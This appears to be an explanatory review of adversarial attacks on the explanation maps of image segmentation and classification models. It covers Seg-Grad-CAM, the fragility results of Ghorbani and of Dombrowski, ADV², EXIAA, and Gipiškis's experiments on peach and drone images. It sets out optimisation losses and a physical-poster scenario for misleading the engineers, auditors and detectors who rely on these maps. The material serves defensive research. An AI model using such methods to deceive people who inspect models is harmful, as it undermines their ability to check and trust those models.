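# Physical adversarial attacks on the explanations of image segmentation models

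## What is an explanation map of a segmentation model, and what would it mean to attack one physically?

A segmentation model is a neural network that assigns a class, such as road, sky or person, to every pixel of an image. An explanation map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is an image-sized map of how much each region of the image contributed to a chosen output of the model. People who build or check segmentation models use these maps to see whether a correct answer rests on sensible evidence. An attack on the map would mislead them about that evidence. A physical attack would do this by changing the scene in front of the camera, for instance with a printed poster, without editing the image file.

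Suppose a driving system correctly labels everything in a street scene where a pedestrian stands beside a bus shelter. An engineer reviewing the recording expects the explanation map for the label "person" to highlight the pedestrian's head and legs, but the brightest region is a poster on the shelter, a couple of metres away. Someone has optimised the poster's pattern to make that region the brightest. With an ordinary advertisement in its place, the labels would have been the same and the map would have centred on the pedestrian. The engineer can't detect the problem from accuracy figures, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model recognises people by what stands next to them.

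### Labels, logits and overlap scores

For each pixel, the model computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the pixel's label, and the softmax function turns the same logits into probabilities. A model with 20 classes produces ten million logits for an image of 1,000 by 500 pixels, but the final labelling records only the highest-scoring class at each pixel. If a pixel's highest two logits are 9 for "person" and 4 for "building", the "person" logit can fall to 6 without changing the label. Most explanation methods use the logits, so they respond to changes that don't show in the labels.

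Two scores measure how well a labelling matches a reference. Let $P$ be the pixels that the model gives to a class and $T$ the pixels that truly belong to it. The Dice coefficient and the intersection over union (IoU) are

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2|P\cap T|}{|P|+|T|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|}.$$

Suppose the pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model labels 80 pixels as person, 72 of them correctly. Dice is then (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 0.80. The union of the two regions is 108 pixels, so IoU is 72/108, or 0.67.

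For an attack, the reference $T$ becomes the labelling of the scene without the attack, and a Dice score near 1 means that the labels barely changed. Shifting the mask of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide sideways by one pixel lowers Dice only to 0.975, but the same shift lowers it to 0.75 for a lamp post 4 pixels wide. Gipiškis (2025), in *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, a doctoral dissertation from Vilnius University, points out that a shift of a few pixels could often escape notice in an industrial setting and still cause substantial damage. A claim that an attack "left the labels unchanged" should therefore come with a Dice score, preferably one for each class.

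### From logits to a map

An image classifier has one logit per class for the whole picture. The simplest explanation map is the gradient of that logit with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the logit would move if the pixel's colour changed slightly. A segmentation model has no single logit to differentiate. The usual remedy, in the notation of Gipiškis, is to choose a set $A$ of pixels, add up the logits of class $c$ over $A$, and differentiate the sum:

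$$g_{c,A}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in A} g_c(x_{ij}),\qquad G_A(x,c)=\frac{\partial g_{c,A}(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ is the input image and $g_c(x_{ij})$ is the logit for class $c$ at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. That logit depends on a wide neighbourhood of pixels, because the network's layers mix information from surrounding pixels. A pixel outside $A$ can therefore score high in $G_A$. In the street scene, where $A$ is the pedestrian's pixels, the poster can score high although it lies wholly outside $A$. Taking absolute values keeps only the size of each influence, and a threshold can then remove the faint ones. Such maps need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but they tend to be noisy.

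Grad-CAM gives a coarser picture. It takes the activations of one layer inside the network, a stack of small feature maps $F^1,\dots,F^K$, and computes a weight for each by averaging the gradient of the class logit over that feature map. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, turned this into Seg-Grad-CAM by putting the sum over $A$ in place of the single logit:

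$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial g_{c,A}(x)}{\partial F^k_{uv}}.$$

$N$ is the number of positions in a feature map, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only regions that count in favour of the class remain. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Vinogradova and colleagues tried the method on Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes. When they set $A$ to the whole image and the class to sky, the brightest region was a tree. They suggest, plausibly, that trees may be highly informative about where sky is. Even a map that nobody has tampered with can therefore highlight an unexpected region.

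The set $A$ enters the formula only through the weights, and each weight applies to the whole of its feature map. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau object in *Seg-XRes-CAM* that a map for a region in the bottom right corner may therefore highlight the top left corner, which is unlikely to have had any effect on that region. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) makes the related criticism that Seg-Grad-CAM inherits Grad-CAM's tendency to highlight regions that contributed nothing. Both papers propose weighting each position by its own gradient. Under the original formula, a poster that strongly activates the feature maps with large weights for "person" would appear bright in the pedestrian's map whether or not it influenced the pedestrian's label. This makes an attack easier, but it also means that an innocent poster with a photograph of a person might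 produce much the same map.

Occlusion methods don't use gradients. They cover part of the image with a grey square, run the model again, and record how far Dice, IoU or the summed logits fall, then repeat this with the square in other positions. Gipiškis found that the Dice scores for different positions often differed only in the third decimal place, so the maps had to be rescaled before any pattern was visible. Summed logits appeared more sensitive. RISE, a related method, uses random masks, and Hasany and colleagues ran 2,000 of them for each map. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) introduced grid saliency, which searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction inside a chosen region.

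### Why the choice of pixels makes this harder than classification

To get a map from a segmentation model, the user must choose $A$ as well as a class, whereas a classifier needs only the class. Published choices of $A$ differ. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) uses the model's own predicted mask. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), on brain tumours, sums the class logits over each whole block of the scan. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), on driving, describes the version in which the user can choose any region of interest. The polyp paper presents its mask as a way of keeping background artefacts out of the map, which is optimistic because the mask affects only the weights.

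The choice of which output pixels to explain can reverse the map's ranking of input pixels. A gradient map for several output pixels is the sum of their individual maps, so opposite contributions cancel. For example, suppose a model has two input pixels and two output pixels, with logits $3x_1+x_2$ and $-2x_1+x_2$. Each logit alone depends mostly on $x_1$, but their sum is $x_1+2x_2$, so the map for both together ranks $x_2$ first.

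Hoyer and colleagues describe a Cityscapes photograph in which two parts of a pedestrian with a stroller had quite different explanation maps. The model mislabelled the arms, head and shoulders as "rider" and correctly labelled the rest of the body as "person". The map for the mislabelled part was bright on the arms and the stroller's handles, perhaps because the handles resemble a bicycle's. The map for the rest of the body was not bright in those areas.

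If $A$ is the predicted mask, an attack that shifts the mask also changes $A$, and the explanation map will differ for that reason alone. Keeping $A$ fixed avoids this problem in an image file, but when the camera moves, $A$ has to follow the pedestrian from frame to frame.

Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond*, ask whether a good explanation map should cover the whole object or only its boundary, and whether the most important features may lie outside the object. Nobody has settled these questions, so an engineer who sees a bright poster in an explanation map has no correct map to compare it with.

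### What counts as an attack on the map

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) divides attacks on explanations into those that manipulate the input and those that manipulate the model. Someone with a poster and no access to the developer's computers is confined to the input. For that case *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) states the attacker's problem for image classifiers: find the change $\delta$ to the image that moves the map as far as possible while the predicted class stays the same and the size of $\delta$ stays within a budget $\epsilon$. Carried over to segmentation, it reads

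$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(G_A(x,c),\,G_A(x+\delta,c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{labels}(x+\delta)\approx\text{labels}(x),\ \ \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,$$

where the middle condition covers every pixel and in practice means a minimum Dice or IoU.

A physical attacker chooses a pattern rather than $\delta$ itself. Printing, daylight, distance, lens, sensor and resizing, which together form the imaging chain, all alter that pattern before it reaches the model. A digital attack usually spreads a faint disturbance over the whole image, whereas a poster can be as garish as the printer allows but is confined to one patch. Because any new object in a scene is liable to alter the explanation map a little, the fair baseline is a plain poster of the same size in the same place, rather than a bare wall.

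Both the labels and the map can change or hold, which leaves three outcomes to keep apart:

- The map changes and the labels hold. This is an explanation attack in the strict sense, and it is the case of the bus shelter.
- The labels change and the map still looks normal. An attacker would want this if some other system inspected the maps for signs of trouble. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes an attack named ADV² that evades such a check on classifiers by making the map of the altered image resemble the map of the clean one.
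- Both change. This is what one should expect from an ordinary output attack, whose aim is to change the prediction.

When an attack changes both the labels and the map, the change in the map may be only a side effect. Maps change with the labels even without an attack. On Cityscapes, Hoyer and colleagues measured which surroundings mattered when the model labelled riders. Bicycles made up 22% of the salient context when the label was right and 10% when the model mistook the rider for a pedestrian. A poster that made the model mislabel the rider would probably shift the map in a similar way, even if its designer had ignored the map. Gipiškis therefore studies the two cases in separate experiments, one on how output attacks affect maps and one on attacks aimed at the maps themselves. In practice, an attack on the map is deliberate if the attacker chose a target beforehand. It then moves the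 map towards that target, such as a bright poster and a dark pedestrian, whereas a side effect moves the map away from the original in no chosen direction.

### Who reads the maps, and what a false one costs

Developers are the most obvious readers of explanation maps. Hasany and colleagues name debugging as a use for explanations, and the 2026 brain-tumour paper uses Grad-CAM to check that the segmentation rests on clinically plausible regions. When a map shows that a model relies on context, Hoyer and colleagues suggest collecting more data to correct it. The engineer at the bus shelter would follow that suggestion and spend weeks fixing a fault the model does not have. A map that wrongly centres on the pedestrian would be worse, because it would hide a real dependence on the surroundings and developers would ship the model without fixing it.

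In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues, some of whom work at the German testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, link the transparency that explanations offer to accountability, and warn that weaknesses in the explanation methods put that transparency in doubt. An outside auditor who accepts explanation maps as evidence could pass an unsafe model or fail a sound one, and would be responsible for that decision.

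Operators have to act on a single image. Gipiškis and colleagues have in mind radiologists and surgeons, who need accurate boundaries around organs and tumours. Posters do not appear in CT scans, so for physical attacks the relevant operators are people supervising drones, vehicles or inspection lines. A misleading map could persuade them to overrule a correct label or trust a wrong one.

Programs as well as people can use explanation maps. Noppel and Wressnegger recount in *SoK* that advances in explanation methods raised expectations that explanations could uncover attacks on learning systems. For segmentation, Hoyer and colleagues propose that salience lying mostly outside an object would strongly indicate an adversarial patch or a misguided prediction. They offer this as a direction for research, and their own results give a reason for caution, because the salience for a rider can fall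 on the bicycle, which is outside the rider. Under attack, a detector built on this idea would miss a patch designed to keep the map looking normal, and it would raise a false alarm at a poster that changed the map but no labels. Someone who could set off false alarms at will might get the detector switched off.

It is an open question whether a printed object can do any of this to a segmentation model. Gipiškis manipulated maps in image files, using gradients from a model he had full access to. The dissertation's general conclusions leave for further research "physical adversarial attacks that take place under real-life conditions" and transfer to black-box models, whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. An outsider using a printed poster would usually face both problems.

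## Why can an explanation map change while the prediction stays the same?

A prediction depends on a function's value, while a gradient map depends on its slope. Two hikers a metre apart on opposite sides of a sharp ridge can stand at the same altitude, though the ground slopes down in opposite directions. Similarly, two nearly identical images can have the same logit but very different gradients. Researchers first showed this on image classifiers, and Gipiškis later extended it to segmentation.

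### Equal values, different slopes

Suppose a model computes its "person" logit from only two pixels, $x_1$ on the pedestrian and $x_2$ on the poster, and takes whichever is larger:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

At the input (1.01, 1.00), the logit is 1.01. A small increase in $x_1$ raises the logit by the same amount, and a small change in $x_2$ has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the map puts all the weight on the pedestrian. At (1.00, 1.01), the logit is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1) and the map puts all the weight on the poster. The attacker has changed each pixel by only 0.01. A real attacker has more freedom, because only the label has to stay the same.

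*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) argues that the map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, so the altered map isn't false and it is the network that is fragile. That is right about gradients, but an engineer reads the map to learn what the label depends on, and here the label hardly depends on the poster. If the engineer covers the poster at (1.00, 1.01), setting $x_2$ to zero, the logit falls only from 1.01 to 1.00.

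An occlusion map might not reveal the attack. Covering the pedestrian leaves the logit at 1.01, so occlusion also ranks the poster first, by a margin of 0.01. Gipiškis had to rescale faint occlusion maps to make any pattern visible, and the same rescaling here would hide how small the margin is.

### The first demonstration

In their survey of more than 50 papers, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods. That work appeared online in 2017 and at a conference in 2019. It used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

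Ghorbani and colleagues attacked maps made by three methods. The first is the plain gradient. The second, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the photograph. The third, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations for the photograph with those for a reference image. For each method, they tried to lower the scores of the top-ranked pixels, to move the map's centre of mass as far as possible, or to concentrate the map in a region they chose. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the map to a cloud above the truck. The predicted labels never changed, and the model's confidence barely changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate.

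Random noise also changed which pixels ranked as most salient. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Low overlap between two maps is therefore weak evidence of an attack. However, the noise did not substantially move the overall shape of the maps. Of the measures they tried, the shift in the centre of mass agreed best with the changes people perceived.

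They explain the fragility with the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which the slope itself changes. A small edit $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so $H$ is zero and no edit can alter its map. For a model with a single bend, $S=q(w\cdot x)$, every pixel's score changes by the same relative amount:

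$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\,q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}.$$

If the attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w\cdot\delta$ becomes $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs even when the length of $w$ is fixed, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and with equal weights the effect is 388 times what the same $\epsilon$ would achieve if $w$ had the same length but only one nonzero weight.

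In the single-bend model, all the scores grow or shrink by the same factor, so the map's pattern does not change, and Ghorbani and colleagues normalise their maps so that only the pattern counts. They also point out that the edit that most changes the slope in this model is the one that most changes the prediction. Adding a second layer removes both limitations. The gradient is then a weighted sum of several patterns, one for each hidden unit, and an attacker can strengthen one pattern relative to the others. In a simplified two-layer network, Ghorbani and colleagues show that the edit with the greatest effect on the map follows a single unit's pattern, whereas the edit with the greatest effect on the prediction mixes them all. An attacker can therefore change the map a lot while changing the prediction only a little.

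The maps for CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, were harder to manipulate. This fits the argument about the number of inputs, but the experiment also used a different network, which may explain some of the difference.

### Making the map match a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set the harder goal of making the whole map match any target they chose, such as an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated". They describe the earlier attacks as untargeted. This understates the attack that brightened the cloud above the truck, but reproducing a complete map requires much more control than brightening a region.

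Write $h(x)$ for the explanation map of an image $x$, $h^t$ for the target map and $x_{adv}$ for the altered image. The attack starts from the original image and adjusts its pixels to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=\|h(x_{adv})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\|^2.$$

The term with $h$ moves the map towards the target, and the term with $g$ keeps the network's output close to the original. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Because $g$ is the full set of class outputs, the attack is designed to preserve the model's confidence in every class as well as the predicted label.

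ReLU networks make the loss hard to reduce. The optimiser needs the derivative of the map with respect to each pixel, and since the map is already a derivative, this is a second derivative. The ReLU function consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. In the two-pixel model, the gradient at (1.3, 1.0) stays at exactly (1, 0) under any small edit, so the optimiser has no information about the nearby ridge.

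Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace ReLU during the optimisation with softplus, a rounded version of the same curve:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z}).$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the bend tighter and the match to ReLU closer. With $\beta=10$, the gradient at (1.3, 1.0) is about (0.95, 0.05), and it shifts a little further towards the poster whenever $x_1$ falls or $x_2$ rises. The optimiser can follow that trend to the ridge. After optimisation, Dombrowski and colleagues test the altered image on the original ReLU network, so their results concern that network. Ghorbani and colleagues had already used the same substitution for ReLU.

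The main experiments used VGG-16, a standard classifier, and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods. These included the plain gradient, integrated gradients and three methods that alter the backward pass through the network. Guided backpropagation discards negative contributions, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score among the units of each layer, and pattern attribution multiplies the weights by learned patterns. In each run, the attack took the explanation map of one photograph as its target and altered another photograph to match it. For example, it gave a picture of a dog the explanation map of a cat.

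For all six methods, the altered maps closely resembled their targets and the images looked almost unchanged. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results for the gradient method on three other networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and also succeeded with LRP on CIFAR-10. The vulnerability therefore affects several networks and explanation methods.

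### Curvature and distance

All the images for which the network gives the same output form a many-dimensional surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who wants to keep the output fixed has to move along the surface. On a flat stretch, the gradient's direction stays the same, and so does the explanation map. But a short step around a sharp bend can turn the gradient and change the explanation map, even though the output is the same.

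Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, with $h$ as the gradient scaled to length 1,

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d_g(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the shortest distance between the images along the surface, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem covers softplus networks and requires that the gradient never become too short. The parameter $\beta$ appears because the second derivative of softplus can reach $\beta/4$, so a tighter bend in each unit allows a sharper bend in the surface.

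In the two-pixel model with $\beta=10$, the inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) lie about 0.014 apart on a curve whose sharpest curvature is about 7.1. The bound therefore allows the map to change by at most 0.1, and it changes by almost exactly that much, from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525) before scaling to length 1. With $\beta=1{,}000$, the maps are very nearly (1, 0) and (0, 1), as in the ReLU version. The bound is then 10, which doesn't restrict the change because two maps of length 1 can differ by at most 2.

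So the theorem gives no protection to an ordinary ReLU network, where the curvature at a kink is infinite. It also sets only an upper limit, and a high limit doesn't prove that a successful attack exists for a particular image. The evidence for that comes from the experiments. The theorem gives a reason why the attacks succeed and why a smoother network should resist them better, which is the basis of several defences. The proof covers only gradient maps, and Dombrowski and colleagues leave its extension to methods such as LRP for later work.

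### An attack without the model's weights

Both of these attacks are white-box, since the optimiser needs gradients from inside the network. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, November 2025) describes an attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanation maps. The attacker first finds the class that the model ranks second for the image, which might be "cat" for a photograph of a dog. The attacker then takes the picture that the model most confidently labels as a cat, uses its explanation map to find the most important pixels, and blends them faintly into the dog photograph. The attack involves no search or repeated adjustment.

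The single step is a real simplification, but Pesce and colleagues overstate the novelty of their method when they say that all earlier ones relied on demanding conditions such as access to the weights. Baniecki and Biecek list two earlier black-box attacks on image explanations, both of which use genetic algorithms.

Pesce and colleagues tested two models on ImageNet photographs: ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. For each image, they added up the absolute differences between the old and new maps and divided by the total of the old map, so two non-negative maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%. They measured the visual similarity of the images with SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images, and compared every attack with Gaussian noise. The table gives results at the faintest blend they tried, for DeepLIFT SHAP,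 a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference images.

| Model | Share of positive pixels blended in | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 2.47 | 1.19 |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
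| ViT-B16 | 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B16 | 80% | 120.5% | 59.0% | 2.25 | 0.54 |

On ViT-B16, a transformer, the attack changed the map about twice as much as noise did. The evidence is much weaker on ResNet-18. With 1% or 5% of the pixels, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did at every blend strength in the paper, and noise also changed the model's confidence less. Pesce and colleagues' conclusion that their method significantly outperforms the baseline therefore holds for ViT-B16 but not for these ResNet-18 results.

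The attack also gives no control over where the map's high scores end up. A large total difference might mean that they have moved to the background or only that they have scattered within the dog. An attacker who wants the map to be bright on a poster and dark on a pedestrian needs that control. An outsider may well be unable to obtain explanation maps at all if only the developer's engineers see them.

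### Does an attack on one explanation method carry over to another?

An attacker often won't know which explanation method the engineer uses, so it matters whether an attack on one method also works on others. Published findings seem to conflict. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), which introduced the ADV² attack, concludes that transfer between methods "seems low". Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, agree. They altered 100 images to make VGG-16's guided backpropagation maps match chosen targets, then computed LRP maps for the same images. For most images, the LRP map moved much less towards the target than the guided backpropagation map did.

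Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) found in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that edits designed against the plain gradient also disturbed integrated gradients, but had less effect on maps averaged over many noisy copies of the image. This transfer would help an attacker, because the plain gradient takes much less computation to attack. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) also reports transfer across models and explanation methods for text, though a direct attack did more damage.

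Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of methods. Integrated gradients uses the same gradients as the plain map, whereas guided backpropagation and LRP each have their own backward-pass rules. In the two-pixel model, the swap changes the integrated gradients map, computed with a black reference image, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), so the attack carries over completely. When the gradient is averaged over noisy copies, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel, the map changes only from about (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53). Wang and colleagues observed this pattern.

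The studies also measure success differently. Rieger and Hansen measure how much closer the map has come to a chosen target, and ADV² has to reproduce the map of the clean image. Wang and colleagues and the text study measure how far the map has moved from the original, so any change counts. It would be unsurprising if disruption transferred between explanation methods and a specific target map did not. No one seems to have tested this idea directly, but it fits all four results. If it is correct, an attacker who only wants to make the maps useless can guess which explanation method is in use, while one who wants the map to highlight the poster needs to know.

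Manipulations transfer between explanation methods more easily when the attacker can alter the model itself. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) notes that when Heo and colleagues changed a network's weights, the manipulation generalised to every explanation method they considered.

### Editing the file after the camera has finished

Baniecki and Biecek's table of attacks lists 25 works, nine of which manipulate explanations by altering the input. Most of the others change the model, the data behind it or both. Most of the surveyed attacks assume the attacker knows the model is a neural network, and eight of the 11 studies of image classifiers use ImageNet. Photographs of physical adversarial objects appear in the survey's background on attacks against predictions.

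All the image attacks described above assume that the attacker edits the image file after capture. Rieger and Hansen state explicitly that their attacker has full control over the input. Dombrowski and colleagues compute a separate set of pixel changes for each photograph, and Pesce and colleagues need the finished photograph to find its second-ranked class. A poster designer has to choose a pattern before the photograph exists and can't edit any pixel outside the poster. Edits this small also have to be very precise. In the two-pixel model, the attack depends on $x_2$ exceeding $x_1$ by 0.01, so an error of 0.02 in either pixel, which sensor noise alone could produce, can put all the weight back on the pedestrian.

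## What has been shown on segmentation models in digital images?

The first attack on the explanation maps of segmentation models also worked by editing image files. Gipiskis, Chiaro and colleagues published it in a 2023 journal article, *The Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Semantic Segmentation in Cyber–Physical Systems*. They attacked the labels in one experiment and the maps in the other. Gipiškis describes the work in detail in the 2025 dissertation.

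The experiments used two sets of images. CTI FoodTech, which makes fruit-pitting machines, supplied 752 photographs of peaches on which its operators had marked the pit and the suture line, the seam of the fruit. Gipiškis merged these into a single "cutting line" class and shrank the images to 192 by 192 pixels. The other set, from Graz University of Technology, has 400 aerial photographs for research on drone safety, with 20 classes such as people, cars and obstacles. Both models were U-Nets, a common type of segmentation network that compresses the image through several layers and then expands it. Their mean Dice scores were 0.778 on the peaches and 0.693 on the drone images, so neither was very accurate. This may have affected the maps, since Gipiškis found that the gradient map of a badly segmented peach was more scattered than those of well-segmented ones.

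### Moving the labels and measuring the maps

To attack the labels, Gipiškis used Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an algorithm that Xie and colleagues developed for segmentation and object detection. The attacker chooses a target class for every pixel. At each step, the algorithm uses gradients to find a small change to the image that raises the target-class logits relative to the original-class logits at the pixels that don't yet have their target class. It applies the change and repeats. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) calls this much harder than attacking a classifier, because the attacker has to change the labels of many pixels instead of a single label for the whole image.

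For each of 25 test peaches, Gipiškis moved the predicted cutting line up, down, left and right, one pixel at a time, until it reached the edge of the image. Gipiškis used each new position as a DAG target and compared the gradient maps before and after the attack using SSIM. Most values were between 0.1 and 0.3, so the maps had changed a great deal. Similarity tended to fall as the target moved further away, faster in some directions than in others. In most cases a thin band around the original mask showed little change.

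The SSIM values were much higher after Gipiškis thresholded the maps to pure black and white. Two mostly black maps match wherever both are black, so the higher values don't mean that the bright regions stayed in place.

Some of the drop in SSIM may occur because $A$ changes with the predicted mask. DAG also adds noise to the image, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise alone changed which pixels were most salient in a classifier's map. Gipiškis reports no SSIM values for random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the drop came from noise.

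DAG seems to have failed on one drone photograph. Gipiškis moved the mask of one class and filled the gap with the image's dominant class, paved area. After 50 iterations the result had hardly changed, even when the target was at the edge of the image. The similarity scores were nearly the same for every target position, which Gipiškis interprets as a sign of a failed attack. A high SSIM can therefore mean either that the map changed little under a successful attack or that the attack did not change the labels. A Dice score between the target mask and the mask DAG achieved would distinguish the two, but Gipiškis reports none for either the peaches or the drone image.

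DAG's failure to move the drone model's mask is weak evidence that the model is robust, because another attack might well have moved it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) runs ten attack variants, including two versions of DAG, and counts the most damaging one for each image.

The choice of measure also affects the result. *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (2024) attacked the labels of image classifiers and compared the maps with an outline of the object instead of with each other, and the overlap hardly changed. This is compatible with the low SSIM values on the peaches, because a map can change completely inside an object and overlap with its outline as much as before.

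### Making the map the target

The other experiment is an explanation attack in the strict sense. It adapts the loss that Dombrowski and colleagues used on classifiers, including the temporary replacement of ReLU by softplus, and adds a third term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\gamma_1\|G_{A_2}(y,c_2)-G_{A_1}(x_{adv},c_1)\|^2+\gamma_2\|g(x)-g(x_{adv})\|^2+\gamma_3\|x-x_{adv}\|^2.$$

As before, $x_{adv}$ is the altered image. The target is the map of class $c_2$ in an image $y$, which can be the same photograph as $x$. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the areas that the model assigns to $c_1$ and $c_2$.

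The map term measures how far the altered image's map for $c_1$ is from the target. The output term compares the class probabilities at every pixel before and after the edit, and helps keep $A_1$ in place so that the map still explains the same output pixels. The image term penalises the square of each change to the image, so altering one pixel by 10 units adds the same penalty as altering 100 pixels by 1 unit each. This favours faint changes spread over many pixels.

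Dombrowski and colleagues did not need a loss term that limits changes to the image. When Gipiškis left this term out, the attack often distorted the image visibly, perhaps because a segmentation model's explanation map is harder to manipulate than a classifier's.

In Gipiškis's example from the drone images, the attack made the explanation map for the vegetation class resemble the map for the person class in the same photograph. The labels looked much the same afterwards. In the peach example, the attack made the map for one fruit's cutting line resemble the map for another's.

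Gipiškis then measured what each term contributes on 30 randomly selected images. The table gives the mean squared errors at the end of the attack, and lower values are better for the attacker in every column.

| Terms in the loss | Peach: map ($10^{-9}$) | Peach: output ($10^{-4}$) | Peach: image ($10^{-6}$) | Drone: map ($10^{-10}$) | Drone: output ($10^{-5}$) | Drone: image ($10^{-6}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
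| Map only | 3.73 | 69.1 | 6.28 | 3.15 | 358 | 570 |
| Map and output | 3.74 | 1.03 | 6.79 | 4.82 | 2.51 | 70.1 |
| Map and image | 3.69 | 62.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 | 5.05 | 19.0 |
| All three | 3.79 | 1.07 | 1.98 | 5.59 | 1.15 | 6.22 |

On the peaches, the extra terms had almost no downside for the attacker. The output term reduced the output error more than 60-fold, the image term reduced the image error to about a third, and the map error stayed within 3% throughout. Gipiškis concludes that the three-term loss performs better than the two-term version, which is correct for the peaches.

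On the drone images, using all three terms instead of the map term alone reduced the output error about 300-fold and the image error about 90-fold, but raised the map error by 77%. Adding the image term to the two-term version made the image error 11 times smaller and the map error 16% larger. Gipiškis suggests that the peach dataset was easier because its images, labels and maps resemble one another and have fewer classes. If so, results on street scenes would probably be more like those on the drone images, and an attacker would have to choose between a map close to the target and an edit that is hard to notice.

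The output errors are small, but they don't measure how many labels changed. With all three terms, the error is equivalent to about four of a peach image's 36,864 pixels switching from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in the other. With the map term alone, the equivalent is about 255 pixels. However, a pixel whose probability for "cutting line" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 changes its label and adds almost nothing to the error. Gipiškis gives no Dice score for the labels before and after this attack. The output error also varied widely between peaches, with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

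### Did the maps reach their targets?

Gipiškis doesn't give the distance between the original and target maps before the attack, so it is hard to tell whether a final map error of $3.79\times10^{-9}$ is small. Its square root is about 0.00006, in units of the gradient. If the gradients in the target map are typically about that size, a completely blank map would have about the same error.

The dissertation is also unclear about how different the peach maps were before the attack. Gipiškis writes that the chosen targets were not similar to the original maps, which made the attack harder, but also that all the peach maps are relatively similar compared with those of the drone images. If two peaches already have similar maps, a small final error is easy to achieve.

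One can still calculate a minimum for the missing distance. When an attack starts from the unaltered image, the output and image terms start at zero, so the map term makes up the whole loss. If the loss was lower at the end than at the start, the initial map error must have been at least the final loss divided by the weight of the map term. With the weights Gipiškis lists, this minimum is $4.0\times10^{-9}$ for the peaches and $6.3\times10^{-10}$ for the drone images.

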